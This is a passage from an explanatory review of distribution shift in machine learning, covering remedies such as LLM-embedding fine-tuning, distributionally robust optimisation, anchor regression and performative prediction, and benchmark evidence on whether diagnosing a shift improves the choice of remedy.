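If nobody recorded C, a proxy may partly substitute for it. Reddy and colleagues simulated data in which Y rose with X within every environment, but a hidden variable made Y fall with X in the pooled data. A regression on X alone estimated a negative slope. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean and standard deviation, corrected the sign, and predictions improved further with a proxy that the hidden variable influences.

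This plausibly explains why models with all the features do so well, and it fits the average accuracies that Reddy and colleagues report. With XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, accuracy in new domains rose from 70% with the causal features to 77% with all features. But their evidence that hidden variables caused the shifts is weak. They take changes in all of P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) as a sign of a hidden common cause, though a higher disease rate and a worse laboratory would together produce the same pattern. They also asked a language model, GPT-4o, to list possible hidden variables, which generates hypotheses but doesn't test them.

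Proxies can also be unstable. The time of a blood test can indicate how worried the doctor is, but it stops doing so when the testing schedule changes. Adding a variable is safest when there is a specific reason to expect P(Y|X, C) to stay the same, as there was for education in the employment model that failed in Maryland.

### Learning from a few target outcomes

When nobody can identify the missing variable, the developer needs outcomes from the target. If there are enough of them, the simplest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch on target data. For linear regression, the expected error above that of the best linear model is roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of labelled cases. A model with 100 features therefore needs about ten times as many cases as a model with 10 to keep this excess error the same. Few hospitals can wait for thousands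 of outcomes, so most need a way to combine a small number of target cases with what the source model has learned.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, studied this on 7,650 shifts between US states. They had three tasks based on census data, which were to predict whether people earned over $50,000, whether they had stayed at the same address for a year, and whether they had public health insurance. Their method has three steps:

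1. Write each person's data as text, in sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]".
2. Use a language model to turn the text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Train a small neural network to predict the outcome from the embedding, using 20,000 people from the source state, then continue training it on 32 labelled people from the target state (fine-tuning).

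The researchers compared 22 algorithms and counted how often each one performed best, excluding shifts where the best method led by a percentage point or less. They measured performance by macro F1 score, which weights both outcomes equally.

| Task | Embeddings best, before fine-tuning | Embeddings best, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Same address | 78% | 86% |
| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

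Fine-tuning helped more when P(Y|X) had changed more. For public insurance, it raised the score by 1.2 points on average over all 2,550 shifts, but by 5.4 points on the 500 with the largest changes. On those 500, the embeddings alone did worse than the original columns, but with fine-tuning they scored 2.2 points above XGBoost.

The comparison slightly favours the fine-tuned networks because they received 32 extra target labels. Every method, including the networks before fine-tuning, had already used 32 to choose its settings. Zeng and colleagues also tested how best to use 64 labels. On two of the tasks, using half for fine-tuning was clearly better than using all 64 to choose settings, but for income it was only marginally better.

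The reason embeddings help is less clear. Zeng and colleagues conjecture that the language model's general knowledge reduces the gap between source and target. But an embedding of the same columns contains no new facts about a person. If it preserves everything in those columns, the chance of the outcome for that person changes between states by exactly as much as it did with the original columns. More likely, embeddings put the data in a form where a small network can learn the change from few examples. Zeng and colleagues also tried to supply new facts by adding Wikipedia descriptions of each state's economy. After fine-tuning, this raised the average score by 1.4 points for public insurance but lowered it for the address task.

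Target outcomes can also help a developer choose between stable predictors, without having to guess in advance which features will keep their relationship to the outcome. Kostin and colleagues analyse this for linear regression. In their procedure, the developer trains several candidate models on the source data, each with a different set of features, and a target model on half of the target cases. The developer discards any candidate whose predictions differ too much from the target model's, then uses the other half of the target cases to combine and narrow down the rest. If no candidates are left, the developer uses the target model. The result is never much worse than retraining from scratch, and it can be far better if one of the candidates is good.

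The procedure still needs a minimum number of target cases, which grows with the number of features. Beyond that, the number required depends mainly on how different the candidates are. To choose reliably between two models whose target errors differ by Δ, any method needs a number of cases at least proportional to 1/Δ. In the example with two causes and two symptoms, if t is 3, the errors of the model with all four features and the model without X₃ differ by 0.83. If t is 1.3, they differ by only 0.02, so the choice takes about 40 times as many cases, but choosing the wrong model increases the error very little.

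## Remedies when the shift is unknown or caused by the model

A developer who has neither a diagnosis of the shift nor outcomes from the target can't adapt a model to its new setting, but can still try to build one that works in many settings. Wang and colleagues compare the two approaches to driving in fog. An adaptive driver checks how thick the fog is and adjusts the lights to match, while a robust driver goes slowly however thick it is. Driving slowly requires no information about the fog, but it wastes time on clear days.

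### Training against the worst distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model to have the lowest possible worst-case risk, instead of the lowest average loss on the source data:

min over f of max over Q in the ambiguity set of E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

For each candidate model f, the developer finds the distribution in the ambiguity set on which it performs worst, then chooses the model with the best worst-case performance. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how many newspapers a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

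In the clinic example, if the ambiguity set contains disease rates from 10% to 40%, DRO selects the rule of flagging patients who test positive, because that rule's worst-case error rate is 14%, compared with 40% for flagging nobody.

### What an ambiguity set assumes

Suppose the developer doesn't want to guess what will change, so they include every distribution within a KL divergence of 0.31 from the source. This set is just large enough to include the new clinic's distribution. The worst-case error rate is still 40% for flagging nobody, but it is now about 42% for flagging positives. DRO therefore selects the classifier that flags nobody, which misclassifies 40% of patients at the new clinic. This satisfies the guarantee of at most 40% error, but the guarantee hasn't helped the developer.

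The divergence ball is too broad because it contains a clinic where the test comes back positive for about 40% of patients whether they are ill or healthy, which makes the test nearly worthless. That clinic is the worst case for flagging positives, and the developer gives up a good rule to guard against it. When the loss is 0 or 1, the worst case in a divergence ball depends only on the source error rate, so DRO gives no reason to prefer a model that does worse at the source.

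A KL ball allows only reweighting, so it assumes that the target contains the same cases as the source in different proportions. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) points out that such balls also ignore how similar two cases are. For example, a sample of 1,000 patients might include some with a blood marker of 9.8 and others with 10.0, but none with 9.9. A target with a single patient at 9.9 is then infinitely far from the sample, while a target made up entirely of copies of one sampled patient is only log 1,000, or about 6.9, away. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) gives this kind of failure as a reason to avoid divergence balls, which can exclude the true distribution while including pathological ones.

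A Wasserstein ball allows inputs to move. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that cases have to move to turn one distribution into another. Raising one reading in 1,000 by 0.2 gives a distance of 0.0002, and raising them all by 0.2 gives 0.2. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) describes the ball's radius as a transportation budget. The worst distribution in the ball can include inputs that never occurred in the sample, which *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) presents as a key difference from KL balls. A Wasserstein ball suits a developer who expects measurement errors or patients slightly unlike those in the source, but it requires a sensible way to measure distance, which is hard to find for images or for records that mix ages with diagnoses.

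### Training for the worst group

A developer who knows which groups of cases might become more common can build the ambiguity set from those groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) do this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* with a method called group DRO. Their set contains every mixture of the groups, so the proportions can change freely while the distribution within each group stays the same. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks and can't exceed the highest of them, so the worst-case risk is the risk on the worst group.

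At the clinic, the groups could be the healthy and the ill:

| Rule | Error among the healthy | Error among the ill | Average error at the source | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Flag positives | 10% | 20% | 11% | 20% |

A model trained to minimize average error flags nobody, while one trained to minimize worst-group error flags positives, which is the better rule at the new clinic.

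Sagawa and colleagues define groups by combining the outcome with an attribute they expect to mislead the model. In one of their datasets, a network has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show a waterbird on land. A network that relied on the background would have a low average error but would fail on this group. The same approach could have exposed the shortcut in the pneumonia network, because a rule that predicts pneumonia from the hospital fails for healthy patients at Mount Sinai. The developer has to know the group of each training example, but not the groups of the cases the model is later used on.

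Worst-group training is also difficult with large neural networks, many of which can classify every training example correctly. This leaves almost no loss to reduce in any group, and the errors on rare groups appear only on new data. Sagawa and colleagues had to stop training early or penalise large parameters much more heavily than usual. Accuracy on the worst group of birds then reached about 85%, compared with at most 60% for ordinary training. They also suggest adding an allowance of C/√n to the training loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant the developer sets. A group of 56 then gets ten times the allowance of a group of 5,600, so training concentrates on groups too small for their training loss to reliably predict their loss on new data.

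Incorrect labels can also misdirect group DRO, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Suppose 30% of one group's labels are randomly wrong. No model can get its error on that group's labels much below 30% except by memorising the mistakes. Lowering another group's error from 25% to 5% would then be a real improvement, but it would not change the worst-group error, which is what group DRO minimises.

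### Small changes to every input

Adversarial training protects a model against people who alter its inputs slightly to cause errors. It minimises

the average over source cases of max over changes δ of size at most ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y)

This is DRO with an ambiguity set that contains every distribution obtained by moving each source input by at most ε without changing its outcome. A Wasserstein ball usually limits only the average movement, so a few cases could move a long way.

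Suppose a model flags patients whose blood marker is above a cut-off. The highest reading among healthy patients is 9.9 and the lowest among ill patients is 10.7, so any cut-off between these values makes no errors on the source data. But if readings can change by up to 0.3, a healthy patient's could rise to 10.2 and an ill patient's could fall to 10.4. Adversarial training therefore puts the cut-off between 10.2 and 10.4, where no change of that size causes an error.

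Adversarial training protects against small changes in every direction, so it might also help with ordinary measurement noise. It need not help with other natural shifts, many of which are large changes in a few directions. If a new laboratory's machine reads two units too high, a cut-off of 10.3 flags healthy patients whose true readings are above 8.3. If the disease becomes more common, individual readings don't move, so protection against movement doesn't help. With images, a new scanner may change every pixel by far more than ε even though a doctor would read the image the same way.

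Some evidence suggests that the protection is specific to the kinds of change used in training. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) cites research in which adversarial training gave about the same robustness as standard training when the changes at test time differed from those in training. That research compared types of artificial change, so it is only indirect evidence about new hospitals.

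### Larger versions of shifts already seen

Source data from several places may show which directions a shift tends to take. Anchor regression uses this information to protect a linear model against larger shifts in the same directions.

In an invented example, X is the dose of a drug, Y is a score for side effects, and H is how ill the patient is, which nobody records. Doctors give sicker patients larger doses, and illness also makes the side effects worse:

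- X = A + H
- Y = X + H + noise

A is the extra dose that a hospital's policy gives every patient. H and the noise each have mean 0 and variance 1. The two source hospitals are of equal size, one with A = 0 and the other with A = 1. The developer wants to predict Y as bX.

Where A is 0, the dose shows exactly how ill a patient is, so the best slope b is 2. At a hospital that gives everyone more of the drug, a large dose no longer indicates the same degree of illness, and a slope of 2 predicts too many side effects. A slope of 1, the drug's own effect, holds under any policy but leaves out what the dose shows about illness.

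Anchor regression chooses a slope between these extremes by minimising

average squared error + (γ − 1) × average over source hospitals of (mean error at that hospital)²

With γ = 1, this is ordinary regression. A higher γ penalises slopes whose predictions are too high or too low on average at either hospital. Kostin and colleagues show that the result is the best linear model for shifts whose mean square is up to γ times that of the shifts in the source data. Here the source shifts have a mean square of 0.5, so γ = 2 covers target policies with A up to 1, and γ = 18 covers those with A up to 3.

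| Method | Slope | Squared error if A = 0 | If A = 1 | If A = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 1.11 | 1.56 | 5.11 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 3.50 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 18 | 1.10 | 1.81 | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| The drug's own effect | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Each setting of γ has the lowest error for the shift it is designed to handle. The developer still has to decide how large that shift might be, but a wrong guess does less harm than it would if the only options were full protection and none.

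### Directions the source data never showed

The two source hospitals had different policies, which made it possible to separate the effect of the drug from that of illness. If both had used A = 0, dose and illness would have been identical for every patient. The data would then fit a drug effect of 2 with no illness effect, a drug effect of 1 with an illness effect of 1, or any other pair that adds up to 2. These pairs imply different errors at a hospital with a new policy, so the developer couldn't calculate a model's worst-case risk, even with unlimited source data.

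Kostin and colleagues call such a risk "partially identified", because the data narrow it to a range of values without settling on one. They propose taking the worst case twice, over the possible shifts and over every set of effects that fits the source data. This requires an outside limit on how large the effects can be. For a shift of size t in a direction that the source never showed, the result in the single-drug example is

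t² × (C + |b|)² + squared error at the source

where the drug's effect is known only to lie between −C and C. The model's slope could be wrong by as much as C + |b|, and a shift of size t multiplies that mistake by t.

If C is 2, a slope of 2 has a squared error of 1 at the source but could have an error of 145 at a hospital with A = 3. A slope of 0 has an error of 5 at the source and at most 41 at the new hospital. No other slope has a lower worst-case error for a shift of that size, so the safest model ignores the dose. Kostin and colleagues describe this as abstaining from prediction in the new direction. For smaller shifts, the best model gives the dose some weight. If A could rise to 0.5, the best slope is 1.2 and its error is at most 4.2.

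A guarantee is therefore still possible in a new direction, but much weaker than in directions seen in the source data. In the earlier table, using the drug's own effect keeps the error at 2.00 however large the shift is. In a new direction, the best guaranteed error grows with the square of the shift.

Kostin and colleagues tested the idea on measurements of gene activity in single cells. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most correlated with it. They trained each model on undisturbed cells and on cells in which researchers had disabled one of the three predictor genes. They then tested it on cells with the same gene disabled, cells with another predictor gene disabled, or a mixture.

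When the test data contained no new shift directions, anchor regression and DRIG, a related method that also uses changes in the variance of the inputs, did best. When some of the directions were new, both did worse than ordinary regression. The model trained for the doubly worst case did better than all three there, and its advantage grew with the share of new directions. Its error also stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger.

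The reversal is a serious warning for anyone who uses anchor regression as general protection against shifts, because the source data can't show whether the next shift will take a new direction. But the study covers one biological dataset with three inputs per model, and the theory applies only to linear relationships. Anchor regression remains a reasonable choice for a developer who expects more of a change that has already happened, such as further increases in dosage.

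### Caution and the size of the set

A larger ambiguity set protects against more shifts but can make a model worse under the likely ones. For example, a developer could use the clinic's original test or the second test, which detects 70% of cases and never gives a false positive. If the set includes disease rates up to 70%, DRO selects the original test. But if only 20% of patients turn out to be ill, the original test is wrong 12% of the time and the second test 6%, so guarding against higher rates that didn't occur has doubled the error rate. Group DRO also selects the original test, because its set includes clinics where every patient is ill.

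Statistical theory offers a rule for choosing the radius, but it accounts for sampling error rather than shift. According to *Distributionally Robust Learning*, a Wasserstein ball around a large enough sample contains, with high confidence, the source distribution that generated the data. As the sample grows, the developer can shrink the radius towards zero, and DRO approaches ordinary training. A hospital that followed this rule with a million source records would have almost no protection against a different disease rate elsewhere. To withstand a shift, the ball must contain the target distribution, and the developer cannot tell whether it does from source records alone, however many there are.

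Changing the shape of the set of distributions may help more than changing its size. *Partition-based Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport with Order Cone Constraints* (2019) notes that using a Wasserstein ball alone can lead to excessively costly decisions, and that other researchers have made the method less cautious by also restricting the distributions' averages or variances. For example, a developer who knows the average age of the new clinic's patients could exclude every distribution with a different average.

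Kuhn and colleagues also support the worst-case criterion with psychological evidence that people dislike unknown probabilities. In the Ellsberg paradox, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mixture, even when the unknown urn offers equal or better odds. This helps explain why worst-case methods appeal to decision-makers, but it doesn't show that the methods lead to better decisions.

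A more basic objection is that worst-case methods rely on an assumption about the shift instead of a diagnosis of it. Choosing the KL ball around the source clinic, for example, amounts to assuming that a nearly worthless test is as plausible as a higher disease rate, even though the choice seems to avoid saying what will change. Researchers often choose such sets for mathematical convenience, and nothing in the source data would show that the assumption is wrong.

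The objection is less damaging when the developer has a reason for the set. Every remedy assumes that something stays the same, and a range of disease rates is a weaker assumption than a single estimate. Bouyamourn (2026), in *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts*, asks researchers to name the direction of the shift they fear before they choose where to run a study. His method then selects sites to limit the worst error from a shift in that direction. In a reanalysis of STAR, an education experiment in Tennessee, the feared shift was that the policy would later reach poorer schools than those in the study. The method performed well in simulations, but this is expected because the simulated shifts went in the direction he had specified. The main benefit of naming the shift is that other people can see the assumption and dispute it.

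When the shift can be diagnosed, using the diagnosis is usually better than planning for the worst case. A clinic that learns its disease rate is 20% can choose the second test without planning for a rate of 70%.

### When the model causes the shift

None of these methods accounts for a target distribution that depends on the model. In performative prediction, people act on a model's predictions and so change the data it will face. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers that the route becomes congested. This can happen without anyone trying to deceive the model, although people sometimes do try, as when loan applicants change their payment habits to improve their scores.

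Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on the distribution it causes:

PR(θ) = E_D(θ)[ℓ(Z; θ)]

Here Z is an input together with its outcome. The usual response to such a shift is to retrain the model on the new data, but the retrained model changes the distribution again. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from deploying it would produce the same model.

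Suppose a lender charges higher interest to customers with a higher predicted risk of default, which makes default more likely. For one group of customers,

actual default rate = 60% + 0.2 × predicted rate

1. The lender starts by predicting 50%, and 70% of these customers default.
2. It retrains the model, which now predicts 70%. Interest rates rise, and 74% default.
3. The next model predicts 74%, and 74.8% default.
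4. The predictions continue towards 75%. At that point, 75% of customers default and retraining changes nothing.

Each round reduces the distance to the stable point by a factor of five, from 25 percentage points to 5, then 1, then 0.2. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always converges to a single stable point if three quantities satisfy ε < γ/β:

- ε is the sensitivity of the distribution, which is the most it can move, in Wasserstein distance, when the parameters change by one unit.
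- β is the smoothness of the loss, which limits how quickly its gradient can change as the data or the parameters change.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, which is the least amount by which it curves upwards. (This γ has nothing to do with the one in anchor regression.)

The distance to the stable point shrinks by a factor of at least γ/(εβ) each time. For the lender, ε is 0.2 and the squared loss has β = γ = 2, which gives the factor of five.

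Retraining can fail if any of these conditions is missing. Suppose a model predicts the chance that a road will be jammed. If it predicts 50% or more, drivers avoid the road and there is no jam. If it predicts less, they all take the road and it jams. After a day with no jam, the retrained model predicts 0%, so the road jams. The next model predicts 100%, so the road is clear. The predictions alternate forever and are wrong every day. A small change in the prediction around 50% reverses the outcome, so no finite ε describes the drivers' response.

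Even when retraining converges, the stable model does not always have the lowest performative risk. The lender's stable prediction of 75% has an average squared error of 0.1875. If the lender instead predicted 83.3%, 76.7% of customers would default and the error would be 0.1833, the lowest possible. This prediction estimates the default rate less accurately, but it pushes more customers into default, which makes their behaviour easier to predict. The model with the lowest performative risk is clearly not the best one for the customers, and probably not for the lender either.

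The gap between a stable point and an optimum can also be much larger. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point is within a distance of 2Lε/γ of every optimum, where L is how quickly the loss can change with the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that a stable point can still be the worst model. In a simple case of its example, θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is θ²/2 − θz, and the model makes the data z = 0.75θ. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each time, so it converges to 0. But the performative risk is −θ²/4, which is lowest at −1 and 1 and highest at 0. A developer who started with θ = 1, one of the two best models, would make it worse with every round of retraining and approach the worst.

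A stable point is easier to check than an optimum. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a developer can test for stability using only the data that the current model causes, whereas proving that a model is optimal requires comparing it with every other model on the data each would cause. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest estimating how the distribution responds to different models, then choosing the model with the lowest predicted performative risk. If people respond in a simple enough way, this takes much less data than trial and error.

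The method depends on that estimate being right and on people continuing to respond in the same way. The standard theory assumes that a given model always causes the same distribution, whichever models came before it. Loan applicants who learned how an earlier model worked may not forget it when the lender introduces a new one.

Some performative effects are intentional. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. If the help works, many of those students graduate and the predictions look wrong. A model retrained on these results could classify such students as low-risk, and the district might stop helping them. To avoid this, the district would have to record who received help and predict whether each student would graduate without it.

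## Whether matching the remedy to the shift works

The advice to match the remedy to the shift depends on three claims:

- The method that copes best with one shift may cope badly with another.
- Someone who diagnoses a shift will choose a better remedy than someone who doesn't.
- No general remedy works well enough to make diagnosis unnecessary.

### Rankings under different shifts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, introduced WhyShift, a benchmark for data in tables. They thought that existing benchmarks contained mostly mild covariate shifts, and checked this with a measure called relative regret:

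relative regret = (target error of the model trained on the source / lowest target error that kind of model can achieve) − 1

If the best model for the source is also the best for the target, the relative regret is zero. At the new clinic, the classifier that flags nobody has a 40% error rate and the best possible rule has 14%, so the relative regret is 186%. Liu and colleagues took five popular datasets, trained a model on the largest demographic group in each (such as white men) and tested it on the smallest (such as non-white women). The relative regret was small every time. A method could therefore do well on these datasets without being able to handle a change in P(Y|X).

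WhyShift compares places and years instead. In one case, a model trained on Californian data to predict who earns over $50,000 is tested on data from Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues used DISDE to divide each loss of accuracy between changes in the inputs and changes in how the inputs relate to the outcome (concept shift). They found that concept shift usually accounted for most of the loss.

How often it did so is less clear, because the paper's summary figures disagree. The introduction gives 80% of the 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than eight points. A later passage gives 87.2% of the same 169 pairs, and adds that concept shift accounted for over 60% of the loss in 70.2% of them. But 169 is also the paper's count of all possible pairs, including one where accuracy fell by only 6.4 points. Neither 87.2% nor 70.2% of 169 is a whole number of pairs, though 41 and 33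 out of 47 would give those percentages. The conclusion still holds, since every version of the figure is well above half, but it may rest on far fewer than 169 severe shifts.

In an August 2025 version, Liu and colleagues expanded the study to 8 datasets, 172 pairs of distributions, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations (methods with particular settings). Concept shift was still the most common kind of shift, and methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

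The 2023 study compared 22 methods on seven pairs, and their ranking varied a lot from pair to pair. DRO methods were competitive when the model moved from Mississippi to Hawaii, from New York City to Bogotá, and from younger to older people, but not on the other four pairs. These results support the claim that rankings change with the shift, but they don't show that the type of shift predicts the ranking, because the moves to Hawaii and Bogotá were mainly concept shifts while the change in age was a covariate shift.

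Tree ensembles such as XGBoost were among the best methods on six of the seven pairs. They lost about as much accuracy as other methods, so Liu and colleagues think the ensembles did well on the target simply because they fitted the source better.

The 2025 version also examines why DRO did no better than ordinary training. The kind of model and its settings affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius did. Namkoong reports in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a talk based partly on this work, that the worst-case distributions didn't match real targets. Training tree ensembles on one of these distributions improved accuracy in the worst of 50 states but greatly reduced overall accuracy. A national agency that must serve every state might accept that tradeoff, but a hospital moving a model to one new city probably wouldn't.

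Earlier research on images had produced similar results. According to Jeon and colleagues, Taori and colleagues found in 2020 that robustness to artificial changes did not guarantee robustness to natural ones. Wiles and colleagues found in 2022 that pretraining and altered training images helped in many cases, but that the best method depended on the dataset and the shift. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve over ERM* cites a series of studies in which importance weighting and DRO did not significantly improve on ordinary training in real applications.

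### Source accuracy as a guide to target accuracy

Several studies of images plotted the target accuracy of many models against their source accuracy and found that the points lay near a straight line, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". Models with higher source accuracy generally had higher target accuracy too. If this were always true, nobody would need a diagnosis to choose between models.

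Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in WhyShift. The R² in the table is the share of the variation in target accuracy that a straight line explains. Each line covers 22 methods, with 200 configurations per method.

| Source and target | Outcome | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger to older people | Income over $50,000 | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
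| New York, 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| California to Oregon | Severe traffic accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Change of address | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| California to Puerto Rico | Income over $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| New York City to Bogotá | Taxi ride over 30 minutes | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |

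Source accuracy predicted target accuracy well for the two pairs where changes in the inputs accounted for most of the loss, and much less well for the other five. Among those five, a larger share of concept shift didn't mean a weaker correlation. The move to Bogotá was entirely a concept shift by this measure and had the highest R² of the five, while the move to Oregon had an R² near zero. A developer who knows that P(Y|X) has changed has reason to distrust source accuracy, but can't tell from the share of concept shift alone how misleading it will be.

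A second benchmark from the same year seems to contradict this. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) tested 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, from hospital readmission to voting, and found a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy. Source accuracy and the change in how common each outcome was together explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy.

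The two results are compatible because TableShift's correlation covers all 15 tasks, while each R² in WhyShift covers a single pair. Suppose every model is about 90% accurate on one task and 70% on another, and loses about five points on both after a shift. The correlation across the two tasks will be very high, even if the most accurate model at the source is the least accurate at the target on each task. In the clinic example, flagging nobody is one point more accurate at the source than flagging positives, but 26 points less accurate at the new clinic. TableShift's correlation is useful for predicting how hard a new setting will be, but a hospital choosing between two models for the same task needs evidence about that task.

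TableShift tested two methods for label shift: group DRO with the outcomes as the groups, and a form of adversarial training. Accuracy fell further on tasks where the outcome frequencies had changed more, and neither method prevented this. Both methods used no target data, because Gardner and colleagues assumed that none was available. The study therefore didn't test the correction that raised accuracy at the new clinic from 60% to 86%, which needs unlabelled target data. Some of the other methods reduced the loss of accuracy from source to target but also lowered source accuracy, and none consistently beat ordinary models.

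### A missing language variable

WhyShift also tries to use a diagnosis. For the shift from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues looked for the people whose chance of a high income changed most. They fitted one model to each place, weighted both datasets towards the kinds of people found in both, and used a small decision tree to describe where the two models' predictions differed. The predictions differed most for college-educated people in jobs such as management, business and education.

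In the first of two remedies based on this result, they added 250 people from Puerto Rico to the training data of five ordinary methods. Adding 250 people from the group that the decision tree had found improved accuracy more than adding 250 chosen at random. This is promising, but the search for that group also needed outcomes from the target, and the researchers had 4,000 target cases. The comparison doesn't show that a developer who could collect only 250 outcomes would have found the right group.

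The other remedy was to add a variable from the census records, each person's proficiency in English. The researchers chose it because the jobs in question depend on communication and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. XGBoost's loss of accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, and target accuracy improved for all 22 methods, a more consistent gain than any change of algorithm in the study produced.

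The same variable made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota. Concept shift accounted for most of the loss there too (65% of 9.9 points), so a developer who knew only the type of shift would have expected the same remedy to work. The developer would also have needed to know why incomes differed. Language explained the difference well for Puerto Rico but poorly for South Dakota, and the researchers identified it from general knowledge and a hint from the decision tree.

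### An aircraft with two possible faults

Testing whether diagnosis leads to a better choice means comparing the remedy that fits the diagnosis with the ones that don't. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) did this in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, using a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. They introduced two shifts: noise in the images, as if the camera had degraded, and a move to an airport not in the training data.

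Two monitors ran at the same time, one on the images and one on the aircraft's position and heading. Each monitor works like a bet:

1. A separate neural network compares an older sample with a newer one and guesses which is newer.
2. The monitor starts with a score of 1. A right guess multiplies the score by about 1.46, and a wrong one by about 0.54.
3. If nothing has changed, the network can do no better than chance, so the score has no tendency to rise, and the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.
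4. If the score does reach 100, the monitor raises an alarm.

Reaching 100 takes at least 13 guesses, even if every guess is right. The monitor for the camera took 15 guesses on average, and the one for the new airport took 22. An older method took 38 and 63, respectively.

Hindy and colleagues tested replacing the camera after an alarm about the images, and retraining the network with more weight on recent images after an alarm about position and heading. They compared these remedies with the opposite ones, with retraining that weighted all images equally, and with doing nothing. The table gives the mean squared error of the network's estimates over 100 trials.

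| | Degraded camera | New airport |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| No remedy | 0.885 | 0.771 |
| Equal-weight retraining | 0.549 | 0.430 |
| Remedy for the other fault | 0.428 | 0.759 |
| Matched remedy | 0.175 | 0.225 |

The matched remedy was clearly the best in both cases. This is unsurprising for the faulty camera, since replacing it removes the shift itself. The new airport is the more informative case. Replacing a working camera barely helped there, while weighted retraining removed about 90% of the added error.

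An operator who could apply every remedy each time might not need a diagnosis. Hindy and colleagues call this approach costly and inefficient. They compared their monitors with scheduled maintenance that applied every remedy at fixed intervals. The monitors had lower error (0.259 against 0.301) when a shift occurred about every 100 iterations and maintenance was equally frequent, but higher error (0.281 against 0.248) when maintenance was twice as frequent. However, the aircraft never crashed with the monitors, while it crashed about four times in 1,000 iterations with the more frequent maintenance.

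Those crashes happened when a shift came soon after maintenance and nobody noticed it until the next round. The monitors prevented them by raising an alarm early, which doesn't require knowing the type of shift. A fairer comparison would have been a single alarm followed by both remedies, which would presumably have prevented the crashes too. The diagnosis may therefore mainly save the cost of unnecessary cameras and retraining. That could be a great deal of money for an airline, but it is a different benefit from lower error.

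The experiment was also easier than most real cases because the researchers knew the possible faults in advance and had built a monitor for each. When they added a change in brightness as a third shift, its monitor raised the first alarm only 89% of the time. In the other cases the camera monitor raised the alarm first, and an operator would have replaced a working camera. Hindy and colleagues acknowledge that their shifts don't fit neatly into covariate, label or concept shift. Knowing that the camera had degraded helped the operator, just as knowing about language helped in Puerto Rico.

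Few experiments seem to use a diagnosis to choose a remedy and then compare that remedy with a wrong one. In Cai and colleagues' employment examples, the remedies that followed from the diagnosis worked, but the researchers already knew what had caused each shift. The evidence that diagnosis improves decisions is encouraging but limited.

### Size and direction

A correct diagnosis can also lead to the wrong choice if it leaves out the size of the shift. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) compares two models for a hospital whose doctors may start to order laboratory tests more or less often. The model that uses the tests has a lower error over a wide range of testing rates, and does worse only if testing drops substantially. The model that ignores the tests has the same error at every testing rate, so a developer who knew only that testing habits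 would change might choose it. A developer who also thought a substantial drop implausible should keep the tests.

The choice between general methods can also depend on what the developer knows about the shift. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares DRO with robust satisficing, in which the user sets an acceptable loss and the method looks for the model whose loss exceeds that level by the least per unit of shift. If the size of the shift is known but its direction isn't, DRO has the better theoretical bound, because the developer can use the known size as the radius of the ambiguity set. If the direction is known and the size is sufficiently uncertain, robust satisficing can have the better bound. The bounds are upper limits on error, so the method with the better bound may not have the lower error in practice.

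### One remedy for several image shifts

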